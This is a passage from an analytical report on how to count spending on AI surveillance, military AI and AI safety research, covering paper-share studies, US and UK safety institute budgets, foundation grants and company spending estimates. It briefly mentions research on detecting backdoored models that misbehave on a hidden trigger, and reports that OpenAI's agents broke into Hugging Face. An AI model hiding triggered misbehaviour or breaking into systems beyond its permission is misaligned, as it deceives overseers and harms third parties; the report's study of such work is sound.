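Small error rates also add up across a long list. Suppose each of the 57 terms appeared in an irrelevant sense in only 2% of patents, independently of the others. The share of harmless patents that contained at least one term would be

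1 − 0.98^57 ≈ 0.68

so the method would label about two-thirds of them as surveillance. Real words don't appear independently, and many terms on the list would almost never appear by accident, so 68% isn't an estimate of the actual error. It does show why each word can look reliable while the full list doesn't.

A paper counts as "used in surveillance" if any patent that cites it contains a listed term. A paper with 30 citing patents is therefore much more likely to qualify than a paper with one, even if both are about recognising fruit.

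With this method, Kalluri and colleagues found that, among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by surveillance patents rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for those from the 2010s. They also report that the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. Much of this rise comes from the growth of patenting in general, since the number of papers cited by any patent grew by a factor of 3.5, from 664 to 2,327. The higher surveillance share accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6.

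The researchers think their counts may be too low, because they could search only the abstract for a few patents, their links between papers and patents miss about a fifth of the real links, and vague language could hide more surveillance. These are possible, but they don't correct for false matches, which push the counts up. Checking by hand how many of a few hundred patents labelled by the word list were really for monitoring people would settle the matter better than arguing over individual words.

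### A narrower count of the same field

By contrast, *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a CSET study (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), estimated that only 5.5% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 14,000 of roughly 260,000, were about visual surveillance.

They first trained software to identify a paper's research task from its title and abstract. From the common and fast-growing tasks, they chose six relevant to watching people: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. They counted every paper on any of these tasks.

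The 5.5% figure excludes general methods, such as removing noise from images, which can improve wedding photos as well as security footage. It also excludes work on tracking vehicles, and the broad term "video surveillance", because it covered more than monitoring people. These exclusions make the figure cautious, but it isn't a minimum for police or state surveillance, because the six tasks it counts have ordinary uses too. Face recognition tags friends in photos, and detecting fake faces protects people's phones and bank accounts.

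The 5.5% and 90% figures differ mainly because the two studies asked different questions. Kalluri and colleagues, who found 90%, asked whether a technology could extract data about people or the places they use. Acharya and colleagues, who found 5.5%, asked whether a paper addressed one of six tasks closely tied to monitoring people. The first study also sampled one elite conference, while the second sampled English-language papers from everywhere. The 90% figure is more useful for estimating how much research surveillance could draw on, and the 5.5% figure is closer to what people mean by researchers who "work on surveillance".

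China's large share of the world's visual surveillance papers mostly reflects how much computer vision research it does. According to CSET, Chinese researchers produced 42% of these papers in 2019, up from 36% in 2015. Surveillance made up about 6% of Chinese computer vision research, close to the world average, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China's share of papers was higher for some tasks, such as re-identifying people across cameras, where it produced 56%.

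Computer vision accounted for about 30% of AI papers worldwide in 2019, so the 5.5% works out at about 1.7% of all AI research, which is within the 1–3% range that Bengio and colleagues cited for safety. On this narrow count, visual surveillance didn't have a much larger share of the research literature than safety. But the two estimates use different methods and years, and the surveillance figure covers only images and video, so it omits work on phone records, online speech and location data.

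None of these percentages can be used as a share of spending, because surveillance money goes mostly to buying and installing equipment. CBP's $1.35 billion for towers may not produce any papers, while a university group can publish several papers on crowd counting for the cost of a few students and some computing time. A country could do almost no surveillance research and still spend heavily on imported systems.

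### Minimum figures for two countries

The best one-year figure for the United States is the $1.7 billion that CBP planned to spend from the 2025 law in fiscal 2026. It is a reasonable minimum for planned federal spending on surveillance technology, because it leaves out the wall budget, immigration enforcement inside the country, the intelligence agencies and CBP's regular budget. State and local police spending would add more. The $1.7 billion isn't a minimum for AI spending, because much of it pays for ordinary hardware.

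The Sharp Eyes notices imply that China spent at least $0.4 billion a year in the late 2010s. That figure covers one programme and only the notices that remained online. It is also too old to describe China's spending in 2026, and comparing it with the American figure wouldn't show which country spends more.

No defensible figure exists for surveillance's share of worldwide AI spending. Calculating one would require data on police and city purchases from many more countries, secret intelligence budgets, and a matching total for AI spending.

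## Counting government money for safety research

Few governments have a budget line for AI safety research. Most of the countable money goes to national safety institutes, which are small public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023.

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) compared the sums governments had announced for these institutes. The United States came last, with at most $10 million, behind Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. But the sums covered different periods, and the American figure per year was "middling at best". The EU had given no period for its initial budget, so the Center assumed five years. Press reports put that budget at €46.5 million, which would be €9.3 million a year over five years or €23 million over two.

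### How to judge an entry

Counting an institute's budget requires checking both the period it covers and what the institute does. An institute may carry out research, test companies' models, write standards or enforce a law. The EU's AI Office mainly enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It needs some research to do that, but counting its whole budget as safety research would overstate how much the EU spends on such research.

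It also matters whether the money is new. Singapore set up a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Listing both the centre and the institute would count the same money twice, and treating the 2024 announcement as new funding would also be wrong.

Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, or an average of C$10 million a year. Some of its research money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, where the programme now has sixteen projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four newest, which each get C$165,000 for one year and may get the same for a second. The total is C$660,000 if none continues and C$1.32 million if all do, so the C$1 million in the title is neither an annual figure nor a sum already spent. The Canadian and American institutes share the initials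 CAISI, so their budget figures are easy to confuse.

Japan opened its institute inside an existing public agency in February 2024 and had announced no budget for it as of the Center for AI Policy's comparison that September. South Korea opened one inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. China's counterpart, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes, so its members probably fund much of their safety work from their ordinary budgets, and a count of institutes would not include that spending.

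### NIST and CAISI

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, Congress did not guarantee CAISI any of it. People tend to lose this distinction when they repeat the figures. In a letter asking Congress for more money, the advocacy group ARI and 25 other organisations described the $10 million simply as allocated to CAISI (ARI, 2026).

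CAISI seems to have received slightly more than the maximum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI's 2026 budget as $11.0 million and its 2027 request as $28.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, gives the corresponding figures for all of NIST's AI work.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 (enacted) | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
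|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 28 |
| NIST's other AI work | 45 | 45 |
| All NIST AI work | 56 | 73 |

The whole increase would go to CAISI. But the administration wants to cut NIST's total budget by 28%, not counting local projects that members of Congress added for 2026.

The same briefing gives CAISI's requested total as $27 million, because it counts only the $16.05 million for expanding the centre. NIST's figure of $28 million seems to include another $0.95 million for routine adjustments to the AI budget.

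Only part of CAISI's budget pays for safety research. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre. Two, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, are about security. The others are spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for evaluating the abilities, weaknesses and security threats of AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, but also for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

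Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon is safety research even in the narrow sense. Promoting exports isn't, though a method developed for testing Chinese models may work just as well on American ones. For 2026, CAISI therefore adds at most $11 million to a narrow count, and NIST adds at most its full $56 million to a broad count that includes standards and measurement.

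### What Congress may provide for 2027

The $28 million is still a request. The House committee's bill gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, within 1% of the amount requested, but doesn't show how much CAISI would get. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its bills on 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Its summary of one bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for CAISI. In the longer *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee backs AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive. Current funding runs out on 11 December.

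A separate bill would make CAISI permanent and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would evaluate security risks from AI and help develop voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The six-year total of $120 million would not count as AI safety funding even if the bill passed, because the bill would only authorise the money. The yearly amount is also less than the administration has requested for 2027.

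Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right amount. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A count of spending should exclude the $100 million and the $84 million, because the first was only proposed and the second is an estimate of need.

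### The National Science Foundation

The NSF probably funds a good deal of safety research, but its $655.2 million request for AI in fiscal 2027 has no separate figure for safety.

The US National Science Foundation's best-known programme dedicated to AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funds research on making machine-learning systems behave safely. Its first awards, in 2023, totalled $10.9 million. The government's yearly share is much smaller than that, because the awards cover several years and some of the programme's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation.

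Other safety projects get money from the NSF's general programmes for computer science. Bengio and colleagues cited a figure of 1–3% for the share of AI publications that are on safety. Applying that share to the $655.2 million gives a crude estimate of about $7 million to $20 million for these projects. The NSF's share may well be above or below the average for the field, so the estimate is only good enough to rule out hundreds of millions of dollars for safety research in the narrow sense.

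Congress also set aside $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Only the share that safety projects use should count as safety funding. Obernolte describes the programme's purpose as helping researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but a team using it to design batteries isn't doing safety research.

Cuts to the NSF's overall budget could shrink its safety research even if no one decides to cut that research specifically. The administration's request would reduce the budget by 55%, and the foundation expects that it would then fund 7% of proposals, down from 18%. The House committee wants a 20% cut, while the Senate committee would give the foundation slightly more than it has now.

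### Safety research that defence agencies fund

Military and intelligence agencies have funded some of the most relevant American research. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme paid researchers to protect AI from deliberately misleading inputs, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a road sign. IARPA's TrojAI programme funded research on detecting models secretly trained to misbehave when they encounter a chosen trigger.

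This money comes from military or intelligence funders, but it pays for safety research, at least in the broad sense. The work on hidden triggers is also close to the narrow sense, because people worried about losing control of AI want to detect, among other things, models that behave well until some condition is met.

Military research on making AI harder to fool is arguably not safety research, because a drone that enemies can't trick is a better weapon as well as a more reliable machine. I suggest counting this research as safety only if people outside the military can use the results.

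GARD's researchers released their testing tools publicly, so civilian developers can use them, whereas a secret test to certify one missile's software helps only the armed forces.

The choice of column affects the safety total far more than the military total. The table compares the $636 million defence request for AI research in 2026 with NIST's $56 million. Suppose 5% of the defence request, or $32 million, is for work on reliability. The 5% is invented, because the Pentagon doesn't publish the real share.

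| Where the $32 million goes | Military AI research | Safety research | Military dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military column | $636 million | $56 million | 11.4 |
| Safety column | $604 million | $88 million | 6.9 |
| Both columns | $636 million | $88 million | 7.2 |

Moving the money to the safety column lowers the military figure by 5% and raises the safety figure by 57%. Counting it in both columns is fine as long as nobody adds the two totals. IARPA's spending isn't in the $636 million, so adding its TrojAI program to the safety column would raise the safety total without lowering the military one.

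### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year in 2025, eight times CAISI's 2026 budget. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million, then became the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. A list of British programmes could count it as three separate bodies by mistake.

AISI tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also does its own research and funds other people's. Its Alignment Project gives grants for alignment research, which is safety research in the narrowest sense. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had about £27 million by February 2026. The funders include companies such as OpenAI and the Canadian programme that Brooks describes, so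 only part of the money comes from the British government. Counting the full £27 million as British and then adding Canada's C$1 million would count the Canadian part twice. The British part may also overlap with AISI's budget.

Counting only AISI would leave out the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate British funder of high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds research into mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely, started with £59 million to spend over several years.

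In October 2026 the government promised AISI more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't specify how many years the money covers. The effect on AISI's yearly budget depends almost entirely on the length of that period.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Increase on £66 million |
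|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | 182% |
| Two years | £60 million | 91% |
| Three years | £40 million | 61% |
| Four years | £30 million | 45% |

Another part of the package gives a weak clue about how many years the funding covers. The Treasury promises £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs and industry, while Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, its funding lasts a little over two years. AISI's money could follow a different schedule. Some of it might also replace funding that was about to end, in which case AISI would grow by less than the table implies.

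### The October package, counted four ways

The Reuters headline shows how a safety figure can grow by including other spending. The items in its report add up to £621 million, but £206 million is for things like a chip design academy, regional mayors and a fund that invests in British AI companies. The items the Treasury lists under "AI Security" total £415 million, or about $555 million.

AISI gets £120 million of the £415 million. Biosecurity gets the largest share, £165 million, with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Another £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences. The remaining £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI tools to find weak points in infrastructure and the wider economy.

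Most of this money is for using AI to make other things safer. Using machine learning to spot a new flu strain, for example, doesn't make any AI system more reliable or easier to oversee. The cyber items are closer to safety research because part of the Cyber Shield money is for planning a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI agents that defend networks. Some of that work could show how to deploy agents safely.

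| Definition | Items counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow sense | AISI | up to £120 million |
| Broad sense, with security meaning the security of AI systems | AISI and some or all of the Cyber Shield | £120–180 million |
| Broad sense, with security also covering defence against hackers | AISI and both cyber items | £250 million |
| Everything under "AI Security" | All four items | £415 million |

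The second row fits the broad sense best, and the true figure is probably near the bottom of its range. The two larger totals are useful for measuring Britain against the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues set for AI research budgets. That target covers defences against cyberattacks, so the comparison should count at least the research in the cyber items. A comparison of AISI with CAISI should use the narrow figure, because CAISI's budget includes no disease laboratories.

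OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, which let researchers use the companies' models without paying. Counting the credits would raise the initiative's total from £165 million to up to £365 million, but they aren't government spending and probably cost the companies less than their listed value.

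## Counting foundation and company money for safety research

Private donors give much more to AI safety than the national safety institutes spend. The largest donor, the US funder Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025, about four times the yearly budget of Britain's institute. Foundations publish many of their grants, so outsiders can check much of this giving. AI companies may spend even more, but they publish so little that outsiders can only guess how much.

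### From $9 million to more than $500 million a year

The 2017 tally of safety organisations, which left out mainstream computer science, put that year's spending at about $9 million. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million for general support. The tally can't have included that whole grant, so even then the total depended heavily on whether money for an AI company counts as safety funding.

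Later estimates used other definitions. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

Grants from the four main funds totaled about $115 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $73 million, the FTX Future Fund roughly $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million, about $2 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX fund closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and some grantees had to return their money.

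The fullest recent list of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs an online platform for charitable grants and appears on its own list. The figures total $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, but Manifund warns that many are best guesses and that some money appears twice.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Organisations working explicitly on superintelligence |
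| 2019 | $40 million | Donors from effective altruism |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce risk from AI |
| 2022 | $115 million | Grants from four funds |
| 2025 | $566 million | Eight funders, with some double counting |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Thirteen funders, mostly plans and projections |

The world spent roughly $100 million to $200 million on AI safety in 2022. People still cite that range as the annual figure, but the 2025 total is three to six times as large. The amount expected for 2026 is nine to eighteen times as large, although it needs some large deductions before it can be treated as a single year's spending.

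### What Coefficient Giving's billion contains

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of both totals. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures exclude biosecurity, which accounts for more than $150 million so far in 2026.

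This billion is a different figure from the one in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. About a third of that went to AI safety.

The 2025 figure for AI also comes in three versions. Coefficient Giving's public database shows $324 million for its AI fund. Manifund gets $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, which is for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. The $351 million figure is the best of the three for AI safety, because the database omits some grants and the second fund seems to support other work too. Not all of it is for research, since it includes fieldbuilding such as training courses, events and career advice.

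The billion for 2026 consists of commitments, many of which cover several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. The largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say how long it should last. If Resolution spends it over four years, the three grants total about $298 million but fund only about $98 million of work a year.

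If the full $1 billion were spread over about three years, it would pay for roughly $330 million of work a year. Older grants would add to this, but they were much smaller. A funder growing this fast commits much more each year than its grantees spend.

Outsiders can trace about half of the $1 billion. By mid-October the database listed $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds. It doesn't include Resolution, Redwood or a $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute, and adding these brings the total to about $527 million.

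### Grants made, grants planned and other causes

The other funders' 2026 figures range from recommended grants to hopes.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–409 million | $1 billion | Commitments, many for several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a page since removed |
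| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | A plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | An estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | An estimate |
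| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mixed |

SFF's figure is among the firmest. The fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started in 2019, recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round. Recommended grants are not always paid, however. In October SFF withdrew a recommendation after objecting to the grantee's public statements. SFF also funds work outside AI, though about $29 million of the $34 million it recommended in 2025 was for AI.

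The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is much less certain. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of recipients. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so the share for making AI models safe could be small.

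Much of the foundation's other giving has nothing to do with AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces the foundation's support for more than $125 million of grants for biological and medical datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and newsrooms. Manifund reports that the foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved grant agreements rather than cash paid, and that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all programmes by late September.

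Longview advises rich donors, so most of the money it directs belongs to other people. It directed more than $75 million in 2025, about $60 million of it to AI safety. Its target for 2026 is $200 million, but doubling the growth in its running total over the first half of the year gave a forecast of about $350 million. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and work on democracy.

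Plans for safety funding sometimes fail. The Navigation Fund, another US foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have appeared, and the fund has removed the figure from its website.

Grants that funders have listed, announced or recommended for 2026 total about $600 million, mostly from Coefficient Giving and SFF. This is a third of the $1.85 billion and includes some money for later years, but it is still three times the upper end of the old estimate.

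Some of the $600 million may also be counted twice, because funders often give to each other. Moskovitz, for example, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money and $29 million of SFF's main round, and was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Including grantees' income adds to the double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET. Open Philanthropy funded CSET's founding, so the same dollar could be counted as Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET, as CSET's grant to FAR.AI and as FAR.AI's income.

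Far larger sums may follow if AI companies go public and their staff and investors become rich enough to give more, but that money doesn't belong in a count for 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers giving to every cause and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much of such wealth would reach AI safety, strictly defined, after allowing for assets that donors can't yet sell, how fast they give and which causes they prefer.

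### Companies' own spending

No leading AI company seems to publish a yearly budget for safety research. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do so on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but this legal duty doesn't commit it to spending any particular amount. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much went to safety.

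*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main points from a close reading of the filing. They include $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but no figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to look like a normal company to investors and is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the filing would be a poor guide to Anthropic's safety spending even if it gave a figure.

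Legislators could ask companies directly for their safety budgets. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports on questions senators asked OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed a safety budget in that exchange so far.

Companies announce what they give to outside researchers. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* promises $2 million for research that counts as safety research in the broad sense. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to research on subjects such as misalignment and oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023, gave most of it away in 2024 and 2025, and now seems to be winding it down. These sums are tiny compared with what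 companies could be spending on their own safety teams.

### Computing pledges, papers and scorecards

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give its new Superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Because the promise covered a fixed amount, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If a company made such a promise when it had 100 units of computing power and had 1,000 units three years later, the team's 20 units would be only 2% of the total, and the company would not have broken its promise.

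OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never got close to the promised 20%. An estimate of OpenAI's safety spending based on the pledge would have been far too high. A share of computing also leaves out salaries, and a company can count the same chips as safety or product computing depending on how it labels the experiment.

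Shares of papers are easier to check. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at CSET, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Like the figure for surveillance papers, this doesn't measure spending. It also misses the safety work that companies keep secret.

One count found 657 preprints on the inner workings of AI models in 2025, up from 34 in 2020, but a list of public AI safety grants included only about $1 million for the subject across all years. Companies, universities and general-purpose grants must have paid for most of the work.

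Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade companies on their policies and practices rather than their spending. A company can raise its grade by adopting a whistleblower protection policy that costs almost nothing, and it may get no credit for an expensive research programme that it doesn't disclose. The grades are useful for judging conduct, but they can't be converted into spending figures.

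### When training a model counts as safety work

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety budget would have to decide what to include. The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to get AI to do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

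RLHF is arguably safety work, because it makes models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, which is alignment in a plain sense. But a company with no interest in safety would still pay for it, because customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions. Preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it went from a safety idea to standard practice.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. A company spends $50 million a year on oversight research and tests for dangerous abilities, $150 million on filters that block misuse, and $600 million on training its models to follow instructions and behave well.

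| What the company counts | Safety spending |
|---|---|
| Oversight research and dangerous-ability tests | $50 million |
| The above plus misuse filters | $200 million |
| The above plus instruction training | $800 million |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures, and the highest is 16 times the lowest. The most sensible rule is probably to count research on new training methods when its purpose is safety, and exclude routine use of methods that every company needs for its products. Applying that rule would require internal records, because the same engineers often do both.

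### An estimate from staff numbers

The most direct substitute for a budget is the number of safety researchers multiplied by the cost of employing them. One such estimate in 2023 put the combined safety spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was based on guesses about the size of each safety team and the assumption that a researcher costs an employer about twice their salary. It probably left out a lot of spending on computing.

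The calculation below updates the method for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. The inputs are assumptions, not company figures.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers per company | 50 | 300 |
| Researchers at three companies | 150 | 900 |
| Yearly cost per researcher, without computing | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Staff cost | $90 million | $1,350 million |
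| Computing per dollar of staff cost | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Computing cost | $45 million | $1,350 million |
| Total | $135 million | $2,700 million |

The low case counts only people who work on safety in the narrow sense. Its headcount is about twice the 2023 estimate's upper limit for these three companies, and its cost per person is the figure that estimate used for OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's $30 million provides a rough check on that cost. If the money lasts two years and supports 30 researchers, each costs about $0.5 million a year, including the group's events and fellowships.

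The high case also includes people who build safeguards and some who train models to behave well. It assumes that competition for staff has pushed up pay, including company shares. Its total is 20 times the low one, and headcount accounts for a factor of six. So the main uncertainty is again who counts as a safety researcher.

Actual spending could exceed the high case, because spending on computing could be much larger. If Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, it would spend $80 billion a year on computing. One percent of that would be $800 million for safety research, more than the high case allows for an average company. The estimate also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, xAI and every Chinese company.

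Foundations gave between $508 million and $566 million in 2025. That falls between the two cases, so it is unclear whether companies or foundations spend more on AI safety.

### Computing and tools given instead of cash

In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million for work on the safety and security of AI agents. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the commitment covers five years, so it averages $50 million a year, and that the researchers will get computing capacity, not grants. Imperial College and groups led by Oxford and University College London are to take part. British cloud companies are supposed to provide the machines, but Nvidia hadn't named the companies or settled the terms.

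At face value, $50 million a year is more than half the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. But the researchers can't use it to hire anyone, and its value depends on how it is measured. Suppose a company gives a laboratory computing with a list price of $10 million. Providing it costs the company $4 million, and without the gift the laboratory would have bought $3 million of computing. The company can announce a $10 million gift, but it has spent $4 million and freed only $3 million of the laboratory's own money. The laboratory may still do much better research with the extra machines, especially if it couldn't otherwise have run large experiments.

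In-kind support like this should therefore have its own line, with Nvidia's pledge listed at $50 million a year and marked as Nvidia's own valuation. EconoTimes also names five British start-ups in which Nvidia plans to invest. The count should exclude those investments because the companies work on subjects such as biological models and quantum computing, not safety research.

A much larger pledge from OpenAI doesn't belong in the safety total either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes AI tools, training and technical help for organisations that run essential services in the United States. The offer may prevent harm, but it mainly helps them defend against hackers. Counting it as safety funding would raise the total by as much as adding another funder the size of Coefficient Giving.

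### Start-ups that sell AI security

Investors also put money into companies that sell products for testing or protecting AI systems. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts this investment at about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025. A few large deals drove the growth. The average deal rose from $18 million to $25 million, while the median fell from $18 million to $9 million. New Market Pitch sells market reports, which is a reason for some caution about these figures.

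Adding the $626 million to the foundations' money would more than double the 2025 total but, as with defence start-ups, this is money the companies have raised rather than spent, and some of it will go on sales staff. Their customers want protection for the AI products they use now, so the companies have little reason to study problems that only future systems will have. Some of them publish useful research, and a careful count would include what they spend on that research instead of what they raise.

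Coefficient Giving now invests in some for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work could affect. The malaria charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same investment in an AI security company could therefore be counted as safety funding, as venture capital and as a donation to fight malaria.

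## Comparing the sums, and what the comparison shows

American budget figures can support a ratio of military to safety money of 4 to 1 or of 3,700 to 1. The table gives both ratios and some in between.

| Fiscal year | Military or surveillance money | Safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | DAWG, enacted: $225.9 million | NIST's AI work, enacted: $56 million | 4 |
| 2026 | DAWG, enacted: $225.9 million | CAISI, enacted: $11 million | 21 |
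| 2026 | Border surveillance, planned: $1.7 billion | CAISI, enacted: $11 million | 150 |
| 2027 | Pentagon AI research, requested: $2.2 billion | NIST's AI work, requested: $73 million | 30 |
| 2027 | Pentagon AI research, requested: $2.2 billion | CAISI, requested: $28 million | 79 |
| 2027 | DAWG, added by the Senate committee: $3 billion | CAISI, requested: $28 million | 107 |
| 2027 | Software that lets drones work together, requested: $4.5 billion | CAISI, requested: $28 million | 160 |
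| 2027 | DAWG, requested: $54.6 billion | CAISI, requested: $28 million | 1,950 |
| 2027 | Drones, autonomy and AI infrastructure, requested: $102.5 billion | CAISI, requested: $28 million | 3,700 |

Nearly all the variation comes from the military figure, which grows about 450-fold between the first row and the last, while the safety figure halves.

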